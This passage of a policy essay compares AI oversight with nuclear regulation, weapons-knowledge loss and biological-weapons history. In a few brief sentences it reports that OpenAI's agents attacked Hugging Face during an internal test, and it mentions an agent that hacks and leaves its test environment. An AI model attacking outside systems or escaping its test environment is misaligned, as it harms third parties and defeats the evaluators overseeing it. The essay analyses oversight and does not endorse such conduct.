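The scheme depends on the third commitment. A country that wants the best chips must accept the safety rules, and a developer cannot escape the rules by moving abroad. O'Keefe compares controlling chips to controlling highly enriched uranium, but the arrangement also resembles the Montreal Protocol. The safety rules correspond to the protocol's phase-out schedule, the export controls to its trade restrictions, and the shared benefits to its fund.

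Two differences make the AI version harder. First, members of the Montreal Protocol refused to sell a product they were giving up anyway, so the refusal cost their exporters little. Chip companies would lose sales in a growing market, and would lobby against a similar refusal. Second, the ozone fund could calculate the cost of converting a factory and pay it, but no one can calculate what a country loses by forgoing its own frontier AI, so its government may always think the offer too small. China is the obvious case, as it was in 1987. It has a large home market and is building its own chip industry, and export controls give it more reason to do so.

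O'Keefe published his proposal in July 2024, and American policy briefly moved towards part of it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries, and blocked sales to rivals such as China. Countries and companies could get more chips by meeting security standards. Those standards dealt mainly with theft and resale and did not require countries to regulate their AI developers, so the rule lacked O'Keefe's first commitment.

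The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. In July it ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip from an earlier generation, to approved customers in China if the American government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set terms that required a separate review of each sale and testing by an independent laboratory, and limited the volume to half of what Nvidia had sold to American customers.

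None of these terms requires China to adopt a safety rule. They earn money and may keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, but they also use up the bargaining power that O'Keefe wanted to draw on, because access sold for a share of the revenue is hard to offer again as a reward for joining a treaty.

The frequent reversals also make it hard for other governments to plan. South Korea could plan around the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions because they were written into the treaty, with fixed dates, and applied to every exporter. A government deciding today whether to accept safety rules in return for chips cannot know whether the offer will survive the next American election, or whether rivals will get the same chips without accepting any rules. Chips for Peace would therefore have to bind the exporting countries as firmly as the buyers, but the United States has so far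 kept the freedom to change the terms alone.

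## How regulators obtain expertise and keep their independence

Under the first commitment in Chips for Peace, each member regulates frontier AI at home, which requires officials who understand the technology. People usually learn a complicated technology by building it, so most experts work, or have worked, for the companies a regulator supervises. A regulator that hires few of them may miss dangers and have to accept what companies tell it, but hiring many risks regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. Even without bribery, inspectors may come to see problems the way the engineers around them do, or avoid upsetting a future employer.

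The United States abolished its first nuclear regulator in 1974, and Japan abolished its own in 2012. Both had too many reasons to favour nuclear power, although the American regulator had plenty of expertise and the Japanese one had much less.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors, and the AEC then had to both promote nuclear power and license it. It could draw on the best nuclear laboratories in the world, and the consultants of 1946 had wanted similar expertise for their international authority.

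The conflict between the AEC's two jobs became obvious in a dispute over emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel stays hot after shutdown, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, pumps must quickly inject more. In late 1970 engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that a real system would fail, but the AEC had been licensing large plants on the assumption that such systems would work.

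The AEC's regulatory staff could not simply order better tests, because the division that developed new reactors controlled most of the money for safety research. The head of that division cared more about a new type of reactor than about the ones already on sale. In January 1972 the AEC began public hearings on its cooling rules. Critics cross-examined its engineers, and several admitted doubts about the official calculations. The hearings took 125 days and badly damaged the AEC's reputation.

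In October 1974 Congress gave the development work to a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The hearings were one reason for this split. Another was that after the 1973 oil embargo the government wanted one agency for all energy research, and reactor licensing did not belong in it.

The same law gave the NRC a research office. The NRC then paid for tests on a small working reactor in Idaho, where engineers simulated a large pipe break in December 1978. The fuel stayed cooler than calculations predicted. Partly because of such tests, the NRC relaxed its cooling rules in 1988. This independent research settled the question in the industry's favour, which a reactor manufacturer's own tests could hardly have done after the hearings.

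### How the NRC gets its expertise

The NRC began stationing inspectors permanently at power plants in 1978 and extended the practice after the accident at Three Mile Island the next year. These resident inspectors are government employees. The plant must give them an office and let them go where they need to, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally moves them after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. NRC employees may not own shares in nuclear companies.

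By law the industry pays nearly all of the NRC's budget, which was about $950 million in 2025. Each reactor's owner pays an annual fee of about $5 million, and companies also pay by the hour for inspections and licence reviews. Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, so a company that dislikes a finding can't retaliate by withholding money.

None of this prevented a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the cooling water. The previous autumn NRC staff had suspected cracks there and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had made that decision largely to spare the owner expense. The resident inspectors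 had known about acid deposits on the lid but were too poorly trained to understand how serious they were.

The NRC has since shrunk, from roughly 4,000 staff in 2010 to 2,800 in early 2025, and it lost almost 200 more in the first half of 2025. That May President Trump ordered it to reorganise and to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its five commissioners. Members of both parties had complained for years, with some justification, that the NRC was slow and expensive. But a regulator that has to work faster with fewer experienced reviewers will probably rely more on the applicants' own analyses. The dismissal also shows that a regulator can lose its independence to the government as well as to the industry.

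### Japan's regulator before and after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed a commission, chaired by the doctor Kiyoshi Kurokawa, that interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and said the regulator's independence "was a mockery".

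The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the ministry's promotional and regulatory posts. Like other Japanese civil servants, they changed jobs every two or three years. This rotation, which governments use partly to prevent cosy relationships, meant that officials left before they had learned enough to challenge an engineer who had spent a career at the plant. Kurokawa's commission concluded that this lack of expertise had itself led to capture, because officials who could not judge a safety question had to ask the power companies.

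In the early 1990s a separate government commission, which was supposed to double-check the regulator, considered whether plants should have to prepare for a long loss of power. It asked the power companies to draft the reasons for not requiring this. In 2008 Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences. It did not give the figure to the regulator, NISA, until March 2011, four days before the disaster.

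NISA also promoted nuclear energy itself. Its officials had asked power companies to fill public meetings with supporters, and a shortage of engineers cannot explain that.

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners need parliament's approval. The environment ministry handles its administration but cannot overrule it. Staff may not return to the offices that promote nuclear power, although the law allowed exceptions for five years. In 2014 the authority roughly doubled its staff, to about 1,000, by absorbing the organisation that had given NISA technical support. Its inspectors used to check items agreed in advance, at set times. Since 2020 they have had free access to plants and records, under a system modelled on the NRC's.

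The new authority has turned down requests from companies. In November 2024 it formally rejected the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor, the first such rejection since 2012.

However, its separation from the old system is incomplete. Officials who began their careers in the economy ministry have held its most senior staff posts, and in 2022 it emerged that some of its staff had met the ministry privately to discuss longer lives for old reactors. It also still depends on the companies for data. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected earthquake data in a way that understated the risk at its Hamaoka plant, a problem the authority had learned about from a tip.

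France tried to protect expert advice by keeping it outside its nuclear regulator. For two decades a separate institute of about 1,700 people advised the regulator and published many of its opinions, so the public could see when the regulator had not followed them. In 2025 the government merged the two to speed up decisions, and opponents feared that disagreements would no longer be made public.

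### AI testing by permission

The AI bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union all belong to organisations that also promote AI, just as NISA belonged to an organisation that promoted nuclear power. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the ministry for science, innovation and technology. Its American counterpart is in the Commerce Department. The EU's AI Office enforces the law on AI models and helps European companies develop and adopt AI.

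| Body | Size | Right to examine | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, for comparison | About 2,800 staff in early 2025 | Free access to plants, and power to suspend licences | Five commissioners |
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year, before new funding | None, companies volunteer | Science and technology ministry |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | None, companies volunteer | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |
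| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information and access to models, and propose fines | European Commission |

AISI has the most money for testing. It received £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models and attracting excellent technical staff, although it pays less than the private sector. Staff presumably come partly for the chance to examine models that almost nobody else outside the companies can see, and if so, an institute that lost this access would soon start to lose staff.

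That nearly happened in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. AISI had no legal right to object and would need legislation to gain one. AISI also said that month that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. But Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

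Support from AI companies is starting to create another kind of dependence. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology industry's trade body, lists £165 million of public money for a new programme that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in access to their models and credits for using them. American reactor owners also pay for their regulator, but the law sets their fees and they can't withdraw them. The new programme isn't a regulator, so the companies' gift matters less than it would at AISI. Still, a government may hesitate to confront companies that contribute so much to its research.

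So far AISI has been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. In a letter that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked it to publish in late November, AISI warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). That warning was about the whole industry, and publishing a damaging finding about one company's product shortly before its release would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

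The American centre is weaker in nearly every respect. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is about one-eighth of AISI's (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Associated Press report on ABC News, 2026). It has stopped publishing its test results, and in August Congress began asking why. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

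In June 2026 President Trump asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Companies may refuse. Nobody has to publish the results or say who took part, and the government has kept the testing framework confidential (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders can't tell whether a review was thorough.

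CAISI's staff also now answer informally to the White House, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters think the centre may gain influence and money. They may be right, since in September companies apparently changed who could test their models because the White House asked them to. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry or the president. Publishing the findings would answer much of this criticism, but the centre has stopped publishing them.

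With so little money, the centre needs partners. Scale, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with it on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried the questions on about 30 models and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised a possible dangerous use. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes a Scale executive on the need to keep such questions secret, because models learn the answers to widely distributed tests. It therefore matters who holds the questions. Meta, which develops frontier models itself, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The purchase is not evidence that Meta has seen the test, but a regulator with its own laboratory would not have to rule out that possibility.

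The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through appointed experts, and inspect source code where necessary. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the office's staff also work on research funding and industrial policy, so only some can test models. In 2025 it sought outside contractors for about €9 million of technical help. The law it enforces also deals mainly with models that companies put on the market, whereas the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test.

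Governments would find it harder to copy the nuclear rules on officials leaving to work for the industry. In the United States, senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, and no former official may ever represent a company in a specific case they handled in government. A reactor engineer could be banned from working for the industry for longer and lose little expertise, because reactors change slowly. An AI researcher banned from frontier companies for two years would miss several generations of models, and might refuse a government job on those terms. A ban on owning shares, like the NRC's, would do less harm and may matter more, because an early employee's shares in an AI company can be worth far more than a civil servant's lifetime salary.

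### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, and they could solve a problem with testing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way, so someone has to examine every step. An evaluator inside the company could read the records of those steps as they accumulate and talk to the engineers who ran the test.

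Resident inspectors, however, work for the government, and a plant can't dismiss them. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and stop using them. An evaluator who expects to need the company's permission next year has a reason to soften its criticism in this year's report. Companies could reduce this pressure without a new law by signing multi-year contracts that name the records the evaluator may see and let it publish without approval, though the evaluator still could not stop a release.

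A dispute over OpenAI in August shows how little outsiders can confirm. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all report to the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologised for repeating the report and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026).

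Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story and that both sides agree senior staff now hold responsibility for separate risks. They disagree about whether these people still form a team. This matters because some dangers span several of those risks, as when an agent that can hack also decides to leave its test environment. An inspector based in the building could have settled the question quickly. The NRC sets the minimum number of licensed operators on each shift at American nuclear plants and examines the operators itself. No AI regulator has comparable rules for a developer's safety staff.

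State law in America requires more disclosure than inspection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and say how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. An early version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may reveal more than an auditor who depends on the company for documents.

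A law requiring audits would need a way to stop developers from picking the most lenient auditor. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set requirements for British testing firms, and that the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them, giving buyers some assurance of quality. But they also want AISI to help those firms grow and win contracts, which would make it both a promoter and a judge of the testing industry. This conflict would be milder than the AEC's, because the firms would not be building dangerous models. AISI would still find it awkward to recommend withdrawing the certificate of a firm it had helped.

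Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools, a simpler kind of AI, to publish independent audits for racial and sexual bias. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits. The law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that hasn't published an audit may have broken the law or may have concluded that the law didn't apply, and the city can't tell which without investigating. Frontier developers would be easier to identify because there are so few of them, but regulators would face the same problem if an audit law let each company decide which of its models were dangerous enough to be covered.

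## How practical knowledge is lost when work stops

A regulator can hire experts, borrow them or station them inside a company, but the experts must first have learned the work by doing it. If the work stops, the documents remain, but the people who did it retire, change jobs and forget. Nuclear weapons design is the best-studied case. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and researchers have asked many of the designers what they knew and how they had learned it.

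### The argument that the bomb could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons could in a qualified sense be uninvented, although strategists often say they cannot. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the diagrams and textbooks would survive, but anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it. In the version reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they suggest that the break in design work might have to last about two generations.

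At the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos in April 1943, a physicist needed only five lectures to explain the idea of the bomb to the first recruits. According to an article in The Independent, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

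Later programmes could learn from this one, yet none of those with well-documented histories was faster.

| Programme | Began | First test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description of the American bomb, from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
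| France | 1955 | 1960 | Scientists who had worked on nuclear materials but not on weapons |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but not the prototype the Soviets had promised |

The Soviet and British teams both tried to copy the American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said that a spy's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The British wrote a manual from memory, hoping it would spare them most of the work done at Los Alamos. In 1944 they had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and the team had twice changed the design it meant to copy.

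Pakistan is a more recent example. American officials said that China had given it a proven design, but that Pakistan still took several years to make it work. One of them said that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

These histories are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium. That usually took far more people and money than the design, so the dates do not show how long the design alone would have taken. Money and urgency also affected how long each country took. Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos, while the Soviet Union had only papers, yet Britain took a year longer. If personal experience had been the main constraint, Britain should have been faster. The most likely explanation is that Stalin gave the bomb top priority, while the British team had to compete with other departments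 for skilled staff.

A second American laboratory, which opened at Livermore in California in September 1952, offers a cleaner comparison. Its staff could read Los Alamos's designs and data and draw on the country's stock of nuclear material, but few of them had designed a weapon. Their first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The tower that held the first device was still standing after the explosion. A hydrogen bomb test the next year released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955.

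In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis uses Livermore's failures to show that documents cannot replace experience. But Livermore had deliberately chosen new designs over proven ones, which would have been risky even for experienced people. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have worked, including those of France and China, which apparently designed their own bombs. Evidently, newcomers could make up for their inexperience by preparing for years and hiring enough people. Dennis allows for this, concluding that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop.

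The same pattern appears in the move to hydrogen bombs. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb made the step faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge matters most for a country's first bomb.

### What an experienced designer knows

The two also interviewed nearly 50 current or retired staff of the weapons laboratories. By then computer programs did most of the calculation, but designers did not fully trust them. Designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of a test came within 25% of it. Experienced designers knew which results to believe and which approximations would cause trouble. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up.

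Judgment mattered in the factories as well. Parts arrived with small nicks and scratches, and throwing them all away would have cost too much. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 reports of such damage a month for each type of weapon, and decided case by case whether it mattered.

A newcomer with the right background in physics took about five years to become useful and about ten to train fully, mostly by working beside someone who had seen many tests. Few people got that far. Dennis puts the number of fully experienced American designers at 50 at the height of the Cold War. The interviews give a higher peak of 80 in about 1976, falling to 50 by the late 1980s, although another designer's estimate for then is about 70. If the number did fall from 80 to 50, the group shrank by more than a third while the United States was still testing regularly, so expertise can be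 lost even without a halt in testing.

Designers had a reason to call their judgment irreplaceable, because governments were debating a ban on nuclear tests and many designers opposed it. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. This is a fair but partial answer. The designers' accounts are also limited because nearly all of them had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, and a simpler weapon would demand less judgment.

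### How fast a small group shrinks

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows what happens to such a group when nobody joins it. If the same share of the remaining experts leaves each year, then

*experts remaining = starting number × e^(−t/T)*

where *t* is the number of years since recruitment stopped and *T* is the average remaining career. With 50 experts and an average of 15 years left, 18 remain after 15 years and 7 after 30.

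The constant rate of departure is unrealistic, because a group with no new members gets older. The table compares it with departures from a group whose members are spread evenly between their first year as an expert and retirement 30 years later. Their average remaining career is also 15 years.

| Years without recruits | Constant rate of departure | Ages spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
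| 10 | 26 | 33 |
| 15 | 18 | 25 |
| 20 | 13 | 17 |
| 30 | 7 | 0 |

The second group declines more slowly at first and then disappears, unless some members can come back from retirement. Veterans of the American biological weapons programme, for example, were still helping to question defectors and carry out inspections in Iraq more than 20 years after President Nixon ended the programme.

To keep the number at 50, the laboratory must replace everyone who leaves. That takes about 3.3 newly trained experts a year at the constant rate of departure (50 ÷ 15), but only about 1.7 in the evenly spread group, where each expert stays for 30 years (50 ÷ 30). Training takes ten years, so the laboratory needs roughly 17 to 33 people in training at any time, or more if some drop out. This delay can hide a halt in recruitment, because the number of experts stays roughly level for a decade if those already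 in training can finish. If the laboratory resumes recruiting only when the number starts to fall, the new recruits will not be ready for another ten years.

Stopping the work is worse than stopping recruitment, because it leaves trainees with nothing to practise on. The model also does not adjust for skills that fade without practice, so a designer who last saw a test 20 years ago still counts as one expert.

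### What the laboratories did after testing ended

In 1995, Los Alamos scientists feared that in 10 or 20 years the United States would be unable to maintain its nuclear weapons or restart production. Los Angeles Times (1995) described how they and colleagues in California were recording what they knew in a secret archive, the Knowledge Preservation Project. Three decades later, the laboratories still maintain the weapons and vouch for them to the president each year. The fear proved exaggerated, though the archive is probably not the main reason.

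A larger reason is money. At a meeting on the future of testing, one laboratory director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before. The government accepted, and the programme began at $4.5 billion a year and later grew to more than $8 billion, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. It paid for machines including the world's most powerful laser, which gave physicists new experiments to run and a reason to stay.

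Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, used this period to answer the uninvention argument. He thought MacKenzie and Spinardi focused too much on a small circle of designers. Knowledge of the weapons was spread over many specialities, and when testing ended much of it changed instead of vanishing. His best example is surveillance, which means taking weapons out of the stockpile and checking how they have aged. The number of engineers doing this work at Los Alamos grew from one or two to about 15, and they learned things about old weapons that the original designers had never needed to know.

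Sims is right that counting designers misses a good deal of expertise. But the United States stopped only the tests and kept the weapons, the laboratories and most of the staff. His evidence therefore shows that knowledge can adapt when people move to related work, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if the work ended. Knowing how a weapon ages is also different from knowing how to design one. The surveillance engineers are well prepared to supervise what still exists after a halt, but they may be much less able to judge a new design, which licensing a restart would require.

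Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who had studied Livermore, described how older scientists at the laboratories were teaching younger ones to maintain devices that neither group could test, and how even replacing an old glue with a new one could worry a design team. The concern has persisted, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to capturing and preserving knowledge.

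Uninvention in the original sense would require nearly the reverse of the American programme. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that lasting disarmament means dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, with tacit knowledge eroding along with the rest. A government would therefore let the experts go if it wanted a halt to last, but keep paying them if it wanted to be able to restart or to recognise someone else's restart.

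### Fogbank

One part of the American system did come close to a complete stop: the production of Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, then closed the plant and dismantled most of it. In 2000 it began planning to refurbish the warheads and needed more of the material. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that the responsible agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left.

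The agency knew this was one of the programme's highest risks and allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant. The plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 staff found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million for the production problems, $23 million for developing a substitute, and $24 million for keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

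People still disagree about what the episode proves. Some reporters took the delay as confirmation that the country was losing its weapons expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that the audit had found terrible management rather than a lack of skill. An agency spokesman also denied that the agency had lost crucial skills, though he told the Los Angeles Times that keeping experienced scientists and training new ones was "an ongoing concern".

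The audit gives the critics plenty of support. The agency had planned to practise in an existing small pilot plant, but moved the money to other weapons. In 2000 it dropped the idea of a substitute because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. The new plant opened a year late, which almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. Poor management turned the risk into a delay, but the risk existed only because the agency had stopped making the material and lost the knowledge of how to make it.

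Staff in the 1980s could have written down some of the knowledge the agency lost, but not all of it. Los Alamos later explained, in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), that the original process had depended on an impurity that modern purification removed from one of the ingredients. The first producers had not known that the impurity mattered, so no retired engineer could have passed this on. The old plant had worked partly by luck, and the surest way to preserve the process would have been to keep the plant running with the same supplies.

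The $69 million spent on relearning was modest for a government, about 2% of what the agency then expected the whole refurbishment to cost. The United States still had its laboratories, a pilot plant and the finished warheads to study. A country without those would probably have needed much longer.

### Three physicists and the open literature

The strongest evidence against the uninvention argument comes from the Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore began in 1964, before the argument was made. The laboratory wanted to find out whether a country with no secret information could design a nuclear weapon. It chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons, and allowed them to use only published sources. A third physicist later replaced one of them. After about two and a half years they had a design that the laboratory judged credible.

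If three beginners could design a bomb in a library, others could do the same after two generations without designers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that even a basic design depends on judgment handed down in person. But the physicists had help that a real country would lack. When they wanted an experiment, they described it on paper, and experienced weapons scientists told them what the result would have been. A country would have to build the equipment, run the experiment and, if it failed, work out why. The three also never had to make anything, and manufacturing caused most of the trouble in the historical programmes. The British veterans of Los Alamos could explain how the bomb worked and list its parts, but did not know how to make several of them.

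MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that experience in civil nuclear power and conventional weapons would help a newcomer, and that nobody can rule out a simpler route to a crude bomb. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group could make one if it obtained the nuclear material. He later co-signed a less alarming analysis, which concluded that such a group would need people with practical experience of the work.

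Stopping weapons development cannot erase the knowledge that the bomb works. Before 1945 the Soviet, French and German governments doubted that a bomb was worth the expense. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and Britain's test in 1952 then persuaded many in France that a smaller power could build one too. Someone who restarts an abandoned technology at least knows that the effort can succeed.

Only a narrower version of the uninvention argument holds up. After a long halt, people could probably still design a basic bomb, but building one would be slower and failures more likely. The halt would do the most damage to the ability to produce advanced weapons that their owners can trust without testing.

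### Why money and instructions were not enough in biology

Biological weapons programmes do not need a scarce material like plutonium, so skill may matter more in them. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examines why several well-funded programmes achieved so little. She finds that success depended on stable teams whose members worked closely together and shared their failures. Secrecy made this harder because managers who feared leaks kept groups apart. Even the Soviet programme, with tens of thousands of staff, had to send people as well as instructions to move a process to a new site, and the new site still needed years.

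Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone with them. It turned to a nerve agent and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. The failure of its biological program fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation, but the cult also made clear scientific mistakes that a better-informed group might have avoided. When a lack of skill, a lack of knowledge and bad management occur together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the failure.

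Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) criticises official threat assessments for assuming that published methods and cheaper equipment make biological weapons easy to produce. Vogel interviewed scientists about their own experiments and found that the published accounts left out craft skills that people learned in person in the laboratory.

Her criticism was fair, but the skill a task requires can fall. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the technique into a machine that any trained worker can operate, so laboratories can still use it after the original technicians retire. Equipment is not always enough, however. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted for its nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s but had still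 not built a bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people and partly because Israel had bombed its reactor.

AI models might also reduce the need for skill by answering a beginner's questions as an experienced colleague would. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports a randomised trial of this. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling steps in work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

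Those percentages amount to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the difference is not meaningful. The high failure rate is more informative. More than 90% of each group failed, even though both had written instructions and one also had an AI tutor. The trial does not rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that, across tasks, AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 times (more than twice as likely).

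The participants were also beginners, who may not know what to ask when an experiment goes wrong. A trained biologist returning to a neglected technique might gain more from the same models. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of them.

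## Leaving nuclear power and keeping a competent regulator

Countries that gave up nuclear power can show whether regulators' skill in judging other people's work fades, as weapons designers' skill in making something work does. Germany is the most useful case because it ran a large nuclear industry, closed it over two decades, and invited foreign regulators to examine its authorities before and after the last reactor stopped.

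People who expect a phase-out to weaken the regulator usually reason as follows:

1. Nuclear careers look like a dead end, so fewer students choose the subject.
2. Reactors close, so inspectors have fewer working plants to learn from.
3. Experienced officials retire, and their replacements know less.
4. The regulator judges safety less well and eventually misses something important.

Any of these steps could happen without the next, so each needs its own evidence.

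| Step | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer students | Enrolment falls further than in countries that kept their reactors | Enrolment holds up, or falls just as fast elsewhere |
| Fewer plants to learn from | Staff who have never reviewed a running reactor make more mistakes | Research reactors, dismantling and foreign plants give them enough practice |
| Retirements | Posts stay empty, or go to people who never catch up | Recruits reach the old standard after training |
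| Weaker judgement | Inspectors miss hazards that their predecessors would have caught | Their decisions prove as sound as before |

Only weaker judgement is a failure of oversight. Nearly all the German evidence concerns the other three steps.

### Germany's long exit

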